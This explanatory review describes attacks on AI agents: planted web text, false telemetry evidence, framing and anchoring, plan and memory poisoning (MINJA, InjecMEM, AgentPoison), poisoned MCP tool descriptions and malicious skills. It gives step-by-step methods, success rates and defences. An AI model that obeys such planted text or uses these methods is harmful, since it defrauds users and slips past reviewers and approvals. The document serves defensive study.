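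An attacker may not need to know which model an agent uses. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models, compared with 39% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Attackers could therefore develop a text that works on the most resistant model and expect it to work on weaker ones.

TRAP is good evidence that planted text could divert the agents of 2025 from ordinary tasks. It covers many combinations and measures success by clicks, which are easy to count without a judge. When Korgul and colleagues repeated 120 of the tests three times, the success rate varied by less than 3%. But all six models are now more than a year old, and the exact rates will not carry over to their successors.

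### False evidence in system logs

Companies increasingly use agents to diagnose faults in their computer systems, a practice called AIOps. These agents read the logs, performance measurements and request records that the systems produce, known as *telemetry*. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider with no special access can put false evidence into that telemetry.

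The attacker sends faulty requests to the company's public website. The site logs the errors, along with parts of the requests that contain the attacker's text. Enough errors trigger an alert that starts the agent, which reads the logs to find the cause. The attacker's text offers a plausible but false explanation for the errors and suggests a fix that would make the system less secure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the general problem that telemetry is an observation channel an adversary can write to.

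Pasquini and colleagues call the method *adversarial reward-hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated objective without doing the intended job. In the adversarial version, the attacker supplies the shortcut, and the agent takes it because it appears to solve the assigned problem.

The tests covered two agent designs and three applications, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent propose one of three harmful fixes: installing software from a malicious source, returning to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. Each combination was run five times, for 180 trials in total. The agent proposed the attacker's fix in about 90% of trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). The rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application that recorded the attacker's text only in web addresses, where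 encoding garbled it. Another language model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim, and a manual check of 20 runs found no mistakes.

To compare this attack with ordinary prompt injection, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false diagnosis with each of ten standard injection phrases and kept the harmful fix and the delivery method. They ran each phrase three times with GPT-4o in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of runs and ignored it in most of the others. The same agent usually accepted the same fix when the text presented it as a diagnosis.

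This comparison is the best evidence so far that misleading information can succeed where commands fail, but it covers only one model and one setting. The planted text also includes a fix as an instruction, so it combines false evidence with a command. A cleaner test would plant only the false cause and let the agent work out the harmful fix itself.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not mentioned, and added it to its report. A human reviewer would then see a recommendation with accurate internal details that an outsider was unlikely to know.

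Pasquini and colleagues stopped all of these attacks by replacing the parts of each record that outsiders can write to with neutral labels such as "User#12". Diagnosing faults rarely depends on what a visitor typed, so the agents could still do their work. A purchasing agent cannot use this defence as easily, because it needs the information in product descriptions and reviews. Bruce Schneier's security blog calls the attack on telemetry an input integrity attack. The term also suits the fake chair ranking, because in both cases the agent reasons correctly from corrupted information.

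### Framing, anchoring and order

An attacker may not need false information. In *framing*, the wording of a fact changes how a reader judges it. In *anchoring*, an early figure pulls later estimates towards it, even if the figure is arbitrary. Psychologists established both effects in people, and Franklin and colleagues collect studies that find similar effects in language models:

- Models make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle. Their answers also depend on the order and labels of the options.
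- In logically equivalent maths problems, the words "more", "less" and "equal" push answers in the direction that the word implies.
- Models judge the same text differently when its attributed author changes.
- Shopping agents that first read distressing personal stories then chose less nutritious groceries within a fixed budget. The effect was large across models and budgets.

The chair seller could carry out such an attack using only true statements. The page might show a high "original" price beside the real one, quote a well-known designer praising the chair, and mention the chair's one weakness in the middle of a long description.

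Several research groups have found that wording and order influence models in different tasks, but the evidence that attackers can exploit this against working agents is much weaker. Most of these studies measure a single answer from a model without tools. The grocery study is closest to the chair purchase, but its stories came before the task and did not favour any product. None of the studies measures how often a seller could win a sale by changing a product page.

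Even a small effect could be profitable. Suppose two chairs are equally good and an agent buys each half the time. If slanted wording raises one chair's share to 60%, its seller gains 1,000 sales in every 10,000 purchases. No single purchase would look wrong, so a tester would need to repeat the purchase about 200 times to detect the change reliably by the usual statistical standards.

Framing may also weaken an agent's checks on itself. Some agents use a second model, or a second pass by the same model, to review an action before taking it. Franklin and colleagues describe text that presents a harmful request as a security exercise or educational example so that the reviewer approves it. Their evidence comes mainly from jailbreaks that people typed into chatbots, so it shows that this framing can work on a model, but not how often it gets past an agent's reviewer. *A Survey on Agentic Security*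 (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that researchers attack self-review less than any other stage of the agent's loop.

### Stories about the model

Attackers could also try to change how a model describes itself. Franklin and colleagues use the term *persona hyperstition* for a feedback loop in which published stories about a model's personality influence its behaviour. "Hyperstition" is an existing term for a fiction that becomes real because people repeat it.

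The loop begins when people publish a description of a model, perhaps as a joke. The model later finds the description through a web search, or its developer includes it in new training data. The model then answers in line with the description, people publish those answers, and the next search returns more text that supports it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a bot that people often call "RoboStalin" because of its writing style. If a user asks for its surname, the bot might search for itself and answer "Stalin".

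They suggest this "arguably" happened in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok described itself in ways that matched posts about it on X. They also cite Shanahan and Singler, who found that esoteric stories about AI from online communities surfaced in long conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

The evidence for persona hyperstition is weaker than for any other attack in this section. The Grok case is a single incident with a disputed explanation, and the Claude conversations do not show that any particular story caused the behaviour. Neither involved an attacker who planted a story and got the intended result. Researchers could test the search route directly by inventing a trait for an agent, publishing it where only some copies of the agent can find it, and comparing how those copies and the others behave.

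If the attack works, a seller could publish articles claiming that a popular purchasing agent is known to be loyal to one brand. An agent that looked itself up would find apparent evidence of its own preferences, again with no command to detect. Planting the articles in training data would be slower and harder to control, since an attacker cannot know which pages a developer will train on. Stored content, covered in the next section, can also change an agent's goals slowly.

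### Manipulating the plan

An agent with a long task usually divides it into smaller steps and records which are finished. An attacker who changes that record can add a step, remove one or mark an unfinished one as complete. If the purchasing agent's notes contain a false record of the manager approving the supplier, the agent may reason correctly from those notes and place the order without asking.

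Truong-Le and colleagues place an attack in this class when it manipulates the agent's choice of goal, task state or planning logic. If an agent simply follows an injected instruction, they count the attack as prompt injection, even though the agent's task changes. Under this rule, the class holds 11 of their 284 attacks, from four sources. They warn that an attacker can redirect a legitimate task through steps that each seem valid, so safety checks that examine one step at a time can miss the attack.

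Neither review suggests that researchers have studied plan manipulation closely. Most attacks in Shahriar and colleagues' survey target reasoning and action selection, which the survey treats as separate from planning. Its results seem to conflict with those of *Agents of Chaos* because the two reviews count different things. Shahriar and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they take effect, so an injected command to buy gift cards falls under action selection in their survey. In *Agents of Chaos*, the same attack falls under prompt injection.

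TRAP's ready-made reasoning steps give the agent a short plan that puts the attacker's click before the user's task, for example as a legal requirement to accept new terms. These texts worked about twice as often as those that told the agent to ignore its instructions, which suggests that adding a step to a plan can be more effective than openly replacing the task. But TRAP's plans lead to a single forbidden click, and a check on that click could stop the attack. TRAP does not test whether an attacker can reach a harmful result through steps that are all permitted.

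Too few studies exist to establish a reliable success rate for such an attack. A longer plan gives the attacker more places to interfere, but it also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake or return to the original task. Existing experiments do not show whether more capable agents are less likely to notice that something is wrong, because they complete each step smoothly, or more likely to notice when the steps do not fit the request.

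Checking the whole sequence would catch some attacks that pass when each step is checked separately. For the chair purchase, the software could add up all spending with a new supplier and ask for approval when the total passes £500. But this works only because someone has already identified the total as important. An attacker could look for another combination that no rule covers, such as a harmless change to a delivery address followed by an ordinary order. A reviewer may also approve such steps one by one. Truong-Le and colleagues note that spreading dangerous behaviour over benign-looking steps can undermine approval by people as well as by models.

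### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Franklin and colleagues give "the industry-standard solution" as an example of wording that could bias an agent, but the phrase would be unremarkable on any product page. Their definition of an agent trap depends on purpose, so a shop that describes its chair this way could be manipulating purchasing agents or simply advertising, and only the shop would know which it intended.

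Truong-Le and colleagues require an attack to have a security effect, which would probably exclude the purchase of an overpriced chair, because the manager authorised a chair purchase. This requirement makes attacks easier to count but leaves out some ways a user can lose money.

A fake laboratory ranking is deceptive whether a person or an agent reads it. A page that shows agents claims it hides from people is also deceptive, because the buyer has no chance to question those claims. True statements with slanted wording are harder to judge. One possible test is whether the user would accept the agent's reason for its choice after seeing it. The office manager would accept "it has better back support" but not "it was first on the list".

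Much advertising aimed at people would fail this test too. Salespeople use the techniques described by Cialdini's principles every day, and most societies tolerate them within limits. Agents may need stricter limits because a seller can test thousands of phrases on a copy of a model, which is impossible with a human customer, and keep the one that sells best. If many buyers use that model, the same phrase may work on all of them.

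Writing pages for agents is not manipulative in itself. A seller who puts the price, dimensions and warranty at the top of a page benefits from models giving more weight to early information, but also helps the agent compare products more accurately. A ban on optimising pages for agents would prevent this useful practice as well as the abuse.

A developer can test what influenced an agent's decision without knowing the seller's intentions. The agent could repeat its comparison with the products in a different order, the brand names hidden and the adjectives removed. If its choice changes, presentation probably influenced the original decision. The test would not expose the fake laboratory ranking, because changing the order and wording would not remove the false claim. Someone would have to contact the laboratory to check it.

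## Attacks on the agent's memory

*Memory poisoning* means planting content in an agent's stored memory or document store so that it affects later tasks. An instruction planted only in the current task's context normally loses its influence when the task ends, because the next task starts with a new context.

### What agents store, and who can write to it

Agents keep several kinds of memory. The purchasing agent from the chair example might use all of these:

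| Kind of memory | What it might hold | Who normally writes it | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session summary | A short account of the chairs compared so far | The agent's software, when a conversation grows long | Any page or message that the agent reads during the session |
| Saved preferences | A note that the manager wants grey fabric | The agent or the user | Content that leads the agent to save a false note |
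| Document store | Contracts, price lists and company policies | Staff and automatic imports | A document that staff or software add to the store |
| Past task records | The request, steps and result of an earlier order | The agent, after each task | Giving the agent a task, or planting content in someone else's |
| Instruction files | Standing rules that the agent loads when it starts | The developer or user, and sometimes the agent | A shared project that contains the file, or an injection that makes the agent edit it |

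An outsider rarely needs a login to poison an agent's memory. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security firm Forcepoint lists support tickets, email footers, workplace chat messages and knowledge-base articles among the possible sources of poisoned entries.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study of memory poisoning, identifies four channels through which content enters an agent's memory. Promptfoo's *Persistent Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* lists them as explicit writes, writes that follow a standing policy, summaries of a long history, and reusable procedures built from experience. Only explicit writes need a request to save something, so a filter that looks for such requests would miss attacks through the other three channels.

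### From write to effect

Forcepoint demonstrated a complete attack on a travel assistant that remembers booking advice between sessions. It had four stages.

*Write.* The attacker publishes a page of travel advice designed to rank well in searches. Hidden text on the page promotes a fake travel provider. When the assistant opens the page, its software extracts the visible and hidden text together, and the assistant saves the recommendation as a useful fact.

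*Storage.* The agent stores the entry in long-term memory alongside genuine ones. Unless the software recorded its source, nothing shows that a stranger wrote it or that the text was hidden. Taking down the page does not remove the entry.

*Recall.* In a later session, the user asks for travel advice, and the software retrieves the entry.

*Effect.* The assistant recommends the fake provider.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the same process with two operations. Let *B*ₛ be the contents of memory after session *s*, *τ*ₛ the record of everything that happened in that session, and *x*ₛ the user's request. Then

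*B*ₛ = write(*B*ₛ₋₁, *τ*ₛ)

*M*ₛ = recall(*B*ₛ₋₁, *x*ₛ)

where *M*ₛ is the memory that enters the context. The attacker changes one observation in one session and nothing else. Because that observation is part of *τ*ₛ, the write operation can carry it into *B*ₛ, and later sessions can recall it. The agent may also save new entries based on the poisoned one, in which case deleting the original would not undo the damage.

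The attack must succeed at every stage, so its overall chance is a product:

*P*(effect) = *P*(stored) × *P*(recalled, if stored) × *P*(acted on, if recalled)

An attack can get false memories retrieved often and still fail to change the agent's answers. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a student project by Arora and Menon at Stanford, trained an attacker that became good at planting credible entries that ranked highly in searches. The target agent often retrieved the false value but still gave the true one, which it had obtained from a tool.

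### How one passage among 100,000 reaches the model

A large store will not fit in the context, so the software has to choose what to recall. It usually does this by *similarity search*. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way, then ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

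cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector, *d* is a passage's vector, and *q* · *d* is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The software places the *k* highest-scoring passages in the context.

Suppose a company's store holds 100,000 passages and an employee asks the agent which bank account to use for Northgate, a furniture supplier. This example uses vectors of three numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. The first number represents payments, the second represents Northgate and the third represents everything else. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity is *q* · *d*.

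- The question is (0.8, 0.6, 0).
- The supplier handbook's page on Northgate gives the real account number, but it also covers deliveries, returns and contacts. Its vector is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), and its score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.77.
- An attacker has sent the company a forged letter about Northgate's account and nothing else, and someone has filed it in the store. Its vector is (0.768, 0.576, 0.28), and its score is 0.8 × 0.768 + 0.6 × 0.576 = 0.96.

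If *k* is 3, the top of the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forged letter with a false account number | 0.96 | Yes |
| 2 | Reminder to pay Northgate within 30 days | 0.85 | Yes |
| 3 | Form for changing a supplier's bank details | 0.81 | Yes |
| 4 | Handbook page with the real account number | 0.77 | No |

The forged letter makes up 0.001% of the store but supplies the only account number that the model receives. It enters the context whenever fewer than *k* passages score higher. Adding a million passages about payroll and holidays would not change this, but three genuine passages that scored above 0.96 would keep the letter out. The risk therefore depends on how many genuine passages closely match the questions that the attacker expects, much more than on the share of the store that is poisoned.

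*MemoryGraft* (2025) cites attacks built on this principle. One of them, CorruptRAG, needs only one poisoned text and no special trigger in the user's question. In "jamming" attacks, a planted document makes the model refuse to answer particular questions.

### Three ways to plant a record

In the best-known experiments, the attacker has progressively less access to the agent's stored records. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes records directly into the agent's memory or document store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, introduced MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary queries, without direct access to the store. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, needed only a single message to plant records, but their attacker must have access to the model's internal values.

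| Attack | How the record gets in | What brings it back | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Direct write access | A trigger phrase in the user's request | A way to get the phrase into the request |
| MINJA | A series of ordinary queries | A particular name or number, such as a patient's ID | A memory shared with the victim |
| InjecMEM | One message, or a compromised tool's output | Any question on a chosen topic | The model's internal values, and a memory that the victim also uses |

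*AgentPoison* describes an automated search for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a small, distinctive region of the embedding space, where the planted records also lie. Few genuine records lie there, so the planted ones face little competition even in a busy store. The attack worked on three different agents. Write access is a much greater obstacle, because an outsider might get a document into a company's store but can seldom insert finished records into an agent's private memory. Tian and colleagues add that the method assumes a static database and a fixed embedding space, while an agent's memory changes with every conversation.

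In **MINJA**, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves all users' requests, along with its own reasoning, in one shared memory. For each new request, the agent retrieves similar records as examples to follow. The attacker might, for example, want questions about patient A to return patient B's data.

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
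2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B and saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent fills in the missing part by imitating the earlier record.
4. After four or five rounds, the claim has disappeared from the question. The agent has saved a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B.

When a doctor later asks about A, the last record is a close match because its question looks normal.

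Dong and colleagues tested medical, shopping and question-answering agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries and then for 76.8% of the victims' queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57% when the attack swapped patients to 99% when it swapped products. On the shopping tasks, GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4 (99% versus 77%), perhaps because it was better at learning from examples. The medical and shopping agents performed almost as well as before on unrelated tasks, so their other users would notice little.

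However, the medical agent started with only four records in memory, and the other agents started with none. Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones, none of which mentioned the patient, drug, product or term under attack. The attacker therefore supplied at least a fifth of the medical agent's records, and its memory held no genuine records about the same patient.

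When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical dataset. It fell only from 96% to 89% on the other, and from 99% to 98% in the shopping test. They suggest that questions in the first dataset are so similar from patient to patient that harmless records displace the planted ones. This matches the worked example above, where only close matches can displace a poisoned passage.

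Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA with and without genuine records already in the agent's memory. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the victim, success fell to 7% and 0%. Increasing the number of planted records from two to four made little difference.

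Retrieving ten records instead of three raised the attack's success rate to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. But the store held only ten records, six genuine and four planted, so a search that returned ten could return all of them. Even when the planted records were certain to reach the context, GPT-4o-mini followed them less often than it did with no genuine examples.

This retest used only one pair of patients and one question. It also made the attack harder in two ways. The planted questions still contained the false claim, which the full version of MINJA removes, and the software compared texts letter by letter, so the extra words made the planted questions worse matches. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison, but their results suggest that protection depends on the number of records about the same patient rather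 than the total. A patient with a long history may be well protected while a new patient in the same hospital is not.

MINJA also fails if each user has a separate memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but this would require the kind of break-in the attack otherwise avoids.

**InjecMEM.** The single message has two parts. The first lists keywords and common questions on a topic such as health, to make the record a good match for almost anything a user might ask about it. MemoryOS, the main system that Tian and colleagues attacked, groups conversations by a mixed score:

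similarity = *λ* × cosine similarity + (1 − *λ*) × keyword overlap

where *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A list of keywords raises both terms.

The second part is a string of tokens tuned to make the model produce a chosen output. Johnson and colleagues used a similar search to find their strings for web pages, but a string in memory may appear anywhere in a long, unpredictable context. Tian and colleagues therefore tuned their string on several simulated contexts of different lengths, placing it in different positions.

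In tests of InjecMEM across 19 topics, MemoryOS retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of questions on the targeted topic. When it did, the model produced the attacker's chosen output 76.6% of the time, for an overall rate of 35.6%. On a second memory system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. InjecMEM's overall rate measures the same thing as MINJA's 76.8%, because both cover every victim query, whether or not the agent retrieved a planted record.

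Tian and colleagues filled the memory in advance with conversations on all 19 topics, which is a fairer test than a nearly empty store. However, they drew these from a collection of only 944 conversations, and afterwards added only conversations on other topics. Retrieval of the planted record still fell from 61% for the first question on the chosen topic to 35% over the first fifty, which they attribute to the growing number of interactions on the topic. A user who often discusses health would keep adding records that compete with the planted one, so its retrieval would probably decline faster in real use. A test with real users' conversations in the memory gave overall rates of 46% for health and 41% for finance, but it measured only the first question.

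The attack also depends closely on the model. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, never worked on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Tuning on two versions raised the success rates on those models to 37% and 64%, but a string tuned on Qwen and Mistral models never worked on Llama. Some memory systems rewrite conversations before saving them, which could destroy the string. The chosen output was an insult, so the experiment measures control over what the model writes, not over what an agent does with its tools.

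MINJA and InjecMEM have not been shown to keep their published success rates when the agent's memory holds many genuine records. Their results apply best to subjects on which the memory holds few such records.

### Entries that load in every session

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of *persistence*, in which an attacker's influence outlasts the step or session where it entered. In *retrieval-dependent* persistence, the attacker's text sits in a document, email or calendar invitation and has no effect until a search returns it. In *retrieval-independent* persistence, the text is in memory that the software adds to every session, such as Gemini's saved information or ChatGPT's saved memories, which researchers have poisoned in practice. An instruction file that loads at the start of every session works the same way.

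Suppose the office manager gives the purchasing agent 200 tasks in a year. Ten concern Northgate, and the search finds the forged letter during six of those. The letter enters the context in those six tasks, while a false line in the agent's instruction file would enter it in all 200.

Retrieval-independent persistence ensures that a memory entry reaches the context without a search. Brodt and colleagues write that this guarantees reactivation, but the model may still ignore the entry. Having more entries in memory gives little protection, because the entry doesn't depend on search results. However, a list of saved preferences is usually short enough for a user to read, unlike 100,000 passages, and a strange entry that affects every task is more likely to be noticed.

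An attacker can reduce that risk with an entry that looks ordinary. *Hidden in Memory* describes *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user. The fact may have no effect for several conversations and then influence one where it is relevant. For example, a false note that the office manager has already approved Northgate would look like any other preference and would matter only when the agent placed an order.

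Security researchers have also demonstrated memory attacks on commercial products. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a 2026 attack on the memory of Anthropic's widely used coding agent Claude Code. The attack altered both the stored memory and other instructions that the agent trusted. If the agent loads those instructions every time it starts, having many other entries in memory would not have protected it. A single poisoned entry could also spread to other sessions, users and helper agents. Habler doesn't report how often the attack succeeded, and the weakness has since been fixed.

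The website Live in the Future reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a complete attack chain against Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. This second-hand report is evidence that the attack is possible on a commercial platform, but it does not show how often the attack would work.

Habler uses the term *trust laundering* for what happens when untrusted material mixes with trusted material in memory and the agent later treats both as its own knowledge. A web page is recognisable as one when the agent first reads it, but a summary in the agent's own words carries fewer signs of its origin. Ye and colleagues found that models rely largely on style, so this rewriting could make a poisoned entry more persuasive. It could also remove details that the attack needs, as it might with InjecMEM's string.

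### False experience and false feedback

Many agents improve without any change to the underlying model by saving records of completed tasks and retrieving the most similar ones as worked examples for a new task. The model then continues the pattern in those examples, which is known as *in-context learning*. MINJA exploits this by planting worked examples that contain a wrong step.

*MemoryGraft* describes an attack that plants records of past successes that never happened. The agent retrieves these records when it faces similar tasks and copies the method, so the attack needs no trigger phrase or command. Live in the Future describes such planted "successful experiences" reaching the agent through ordinary documentation. The agent starts to skip validation steps, reuse out-of-date results and run risky automation because its memory contains false examples of those habits working.

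An agent that checks facts against a tool can reject a false fact in its memory and still be misled by a false example. Arora and Menon's agent ignored a poisoned value because it checked a tool. The medical agent attacked in MINJA also queries the real database, but a planted example leads it to retrieve accurate data about the wrong patient. Checking a tool helps only if the agent chooses the right check, and worked examples influence that choice.

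False examples can also be hard to recognise one at a time. According to *MemIncept*, records that strongly change an agent's behaviour tend to look malicious, while harmless-looking records tend to have little effect. The attack therefore generates a set of ordinary-looking queries whose saved records influence the agent together. A reviewer who examines each record separately could approve them all.

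Agents also use feedback to decide which records to keep. Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent that saved a record only if the task had ended satisfactorily, and they assumed the user could judge this. That filter does not protect the agent when the user is the attacker. MINJA's results do not show how much damage false feedback could do by itself, because the attacker also supplied the false reasoning.

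A few ratings could change which method an agent prefers. Suppose the purchasing agent ranks its saved methods by average rating, and the top one has 40 ratings averaging 4.2 out of 5. An attacker completes a task by a method that skips the supplier check, and rates it 5 on five occasions. The new method now ranks first, with only 5 of the 45 ratings. Requiring at least 20 ratings would slow the attacker down, but someone with several accounts could supply them. It would also keep the agent from learning about rare tasks, where a planted record has the fewest others to compete with.

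### Effects that appear late

In most published memory attacks, the attacker plants an entry that causes harm later. Of the 34 attacks on memory and document stores in Truong-Le and colleagues' review, 31 take effect only when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted entry. Lasting control over the agent is one of the attacker's objectives in 15 of the 34.

In a 2026 study in *IEEE Access*, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined the delay between planting an attack and the harm it causes. They simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, in four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The colleague explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that they followed the agent's behaviour over time instead of recording only whether each attack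 succeeded. Some attacks were difficult to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could pass evaluations of single steps and became visible only in later interactions.

These results come from simulations and concern when an effect appears. In a real memory store, an entry would still have to stay there and keep appearing in search results long enough to take effect. Attacks that cause gradual drift may be less affected by this than those that plant a single record, because the attacker can keep adding entries.

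Drift can also defeat a check that looks reasonable. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a note of its £500 limit for new suppliers and updates the note from company documents. To prevent sudden changes, its software rejects any update of more than 10%. An attacker who can influence those documents raises the limit by 10% a month. After *n* months the limit is

500 × 1.1ⁿ

which passes £1,500 after a year, although the software approved every change. Comparing each new value with the original £500 would stop the attack in the second month. But the company may also raise its limit for good reasons, and then someone has to decide which changes should become the new starting point.

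## Attacks on the agent's choice and use of tools

An agent changes things outside its context by calling tools, so a hijacked goal or a poisoned memory usually has to lead to a tool call before anyone loses money or data. Attackers can also interfere directly with how the agent finds, chooses and uses its tools. These attacks form the largest class in Truong-Le and colleagues' review, with 70 of the 284. In 52 of the 70, the attacker wants the agent to take an unauthorised action.

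### A tool call, step by step

Suppose the user asks the dinner assistant to email Priya the restaurant's name. The assistant has tools for mail, calendar and the web, plus a weather tool from a developer the user doesn't know. It reaches these tools through MCP servers, which are programs that each offer one or more tools.

| Step | What happens | What an attacker can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The assistant's software asks each server for its tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and copies them into the context | Whoever runs a server writes its descriptions |
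| Selection | The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks the mail tool | A rival tool's description can claim that the mail tool is out of date |
| Parameters | The model fills in the recipient, subject and text | A rule in another tool's description, or in a planted email, can change the recipient |
| Execution | The mail server checks the assistant's credentials and sends the message | A malicious tool can run harmful code, and an honest one will carry out a harmful request |
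| Reading the result | The tool's output becomes the newest observation | A malicious tool can return false results or instructions, and an honest one can pass on a stranger's text |

The model sees all the descriptions at once. If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the descriptions of the *n* available tools, it draws tool *i* and parameters *θ* from

*p*(*i*, *θ* | *U*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, *M*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *O*ₜ)

Every tool's description can therefore affect every tool call. A sentence in the weather tool's description could change who receives an email that the mail tool sends, even if the weather tool never runs. All but two of the 70 attacks in Truong-Le and colleagues' class involve discovering, selecting or invoking tools.

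### Poisoned descriptions

*Tool poisoning* means manipulating a tool's description, parameters or output so that the agent chooses or uses it wrongly. In the simplest version, the attacker advertises a malicious tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for testing MCP security, compared several kinds of misleading description and ran each case ten times. Agents used the malicious tool more than 80% of the time with the most effective kind, which called the original method obsolete and named a replacement.

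Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, studied a less visible version, in which the poisoned tool never runs and a legitimate tool does the harm. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, wrote 1,348 test cases and tried them on 20 model configurations. The cases followed three patterns:

- The poisoned tool offers something the user asks for, such as the time, and its description demands that the agent first read a private file. This worked 36.7% of the time on average.
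- The poisoned tool poses as a background security check, and its description sets a rule for all file operations. This worked 26.7% of the time.
- The description sets a rule that changes a parameter of another tool, such as the recipient of an email. This worked 46.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the third pattern works best because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted and only one detail is wrong. The overall average was 36.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. The models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases.

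A malicious tool description needs different wording from an injected web page. When Wang and colleagues moved commands from an existing test of malicious tool outputs into tool descriptions, the success rate on one small model was 0.1%, against 42% for their own texts in *MCPTox*. A bare command stands out in a tool's output because the output is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many that the model read earlier and has to specify when its instruction applies. The *MCPTox* texts therefore combine a condition, an action and a plausible reason. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions raised the success rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

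Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their results support this for reasoning but are mixed for model size. Turning on the reasoning mode of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the rate from 14% to 42%, and the larger versions showed similar jumps. With reasoning on, the rates for the 8-, 14-, 32- and 235-billion-parameter versions were 42%, 27%, 59% and 51%.

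The tests counted an attack as successful when the model issued the harmful call, so the results do not show how many calls a real system would have carried out. The success rates also leave invalid outputs out of the total, which makes them higher for models that often produce such outputs. All the models are from 2025 or earlier. The study is still good evidence that a tool can do harm without running, because the attack worked to some degree on all ten families of models tested.

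### Tools that change after approval, and outputs that carry instructions

A user typically approves a tool once, but its maker can change it later. In a *rug pull*, a tool is harmless during inspection but becomes malicious after people have installed it. The weather tool's server could return an accurate description in the first week and a poisoned one in the second, and an assistant that stores only the tool's name would load the new text without asking the user again. Software can catch this by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and comparing it at each connection. This check cannot catch a change to the program on the maker's server if the description stays the same. *MCPTox* used fixed descriptions, so its rates do not cover rug pulls.

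Attacks can also enter through a tool's output or a resource it supplies, and take effect as soon as the agent processes it. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 18 attacks of this kind. The tool itself need not be malicious. A mail tool works correctly when it returns a stranger's email, including any instructions in it, so a security review of the tool would find no fault.

### Malicious skills, and why a code review misses them

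A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts for the agent to run. The agent's software puts each skill's name and short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the description enters the context before any request from the user, even if the agent never uses the skill.

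Attackers have already used the public marketplaces where people share skills to distribute malicious ones. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the security company Snyk of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the marketplace ClawHub, and a report by Antiy CERT of a campaign that uploaded 1,184 malicious skills. Guo, Jia and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills themselves. Two accounts had published 81% of these, so the collection mostly reflects one campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

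In 86% of the 703, the instructions led the agent to install malware by presenting it as a trustworthy-looking prerequisite. A reviewer who checked only the scripts in such a folder could find nothing wrong, because the harmful code was elsewhere and the instruction to fetch it was written in ordinary English.

Poisoned tool descriptions escape code review because they are not code, yet they affect what the agent does as directly as code would. The program behind a weather tool can be flawless while its description makes the agent redirect the user's email.

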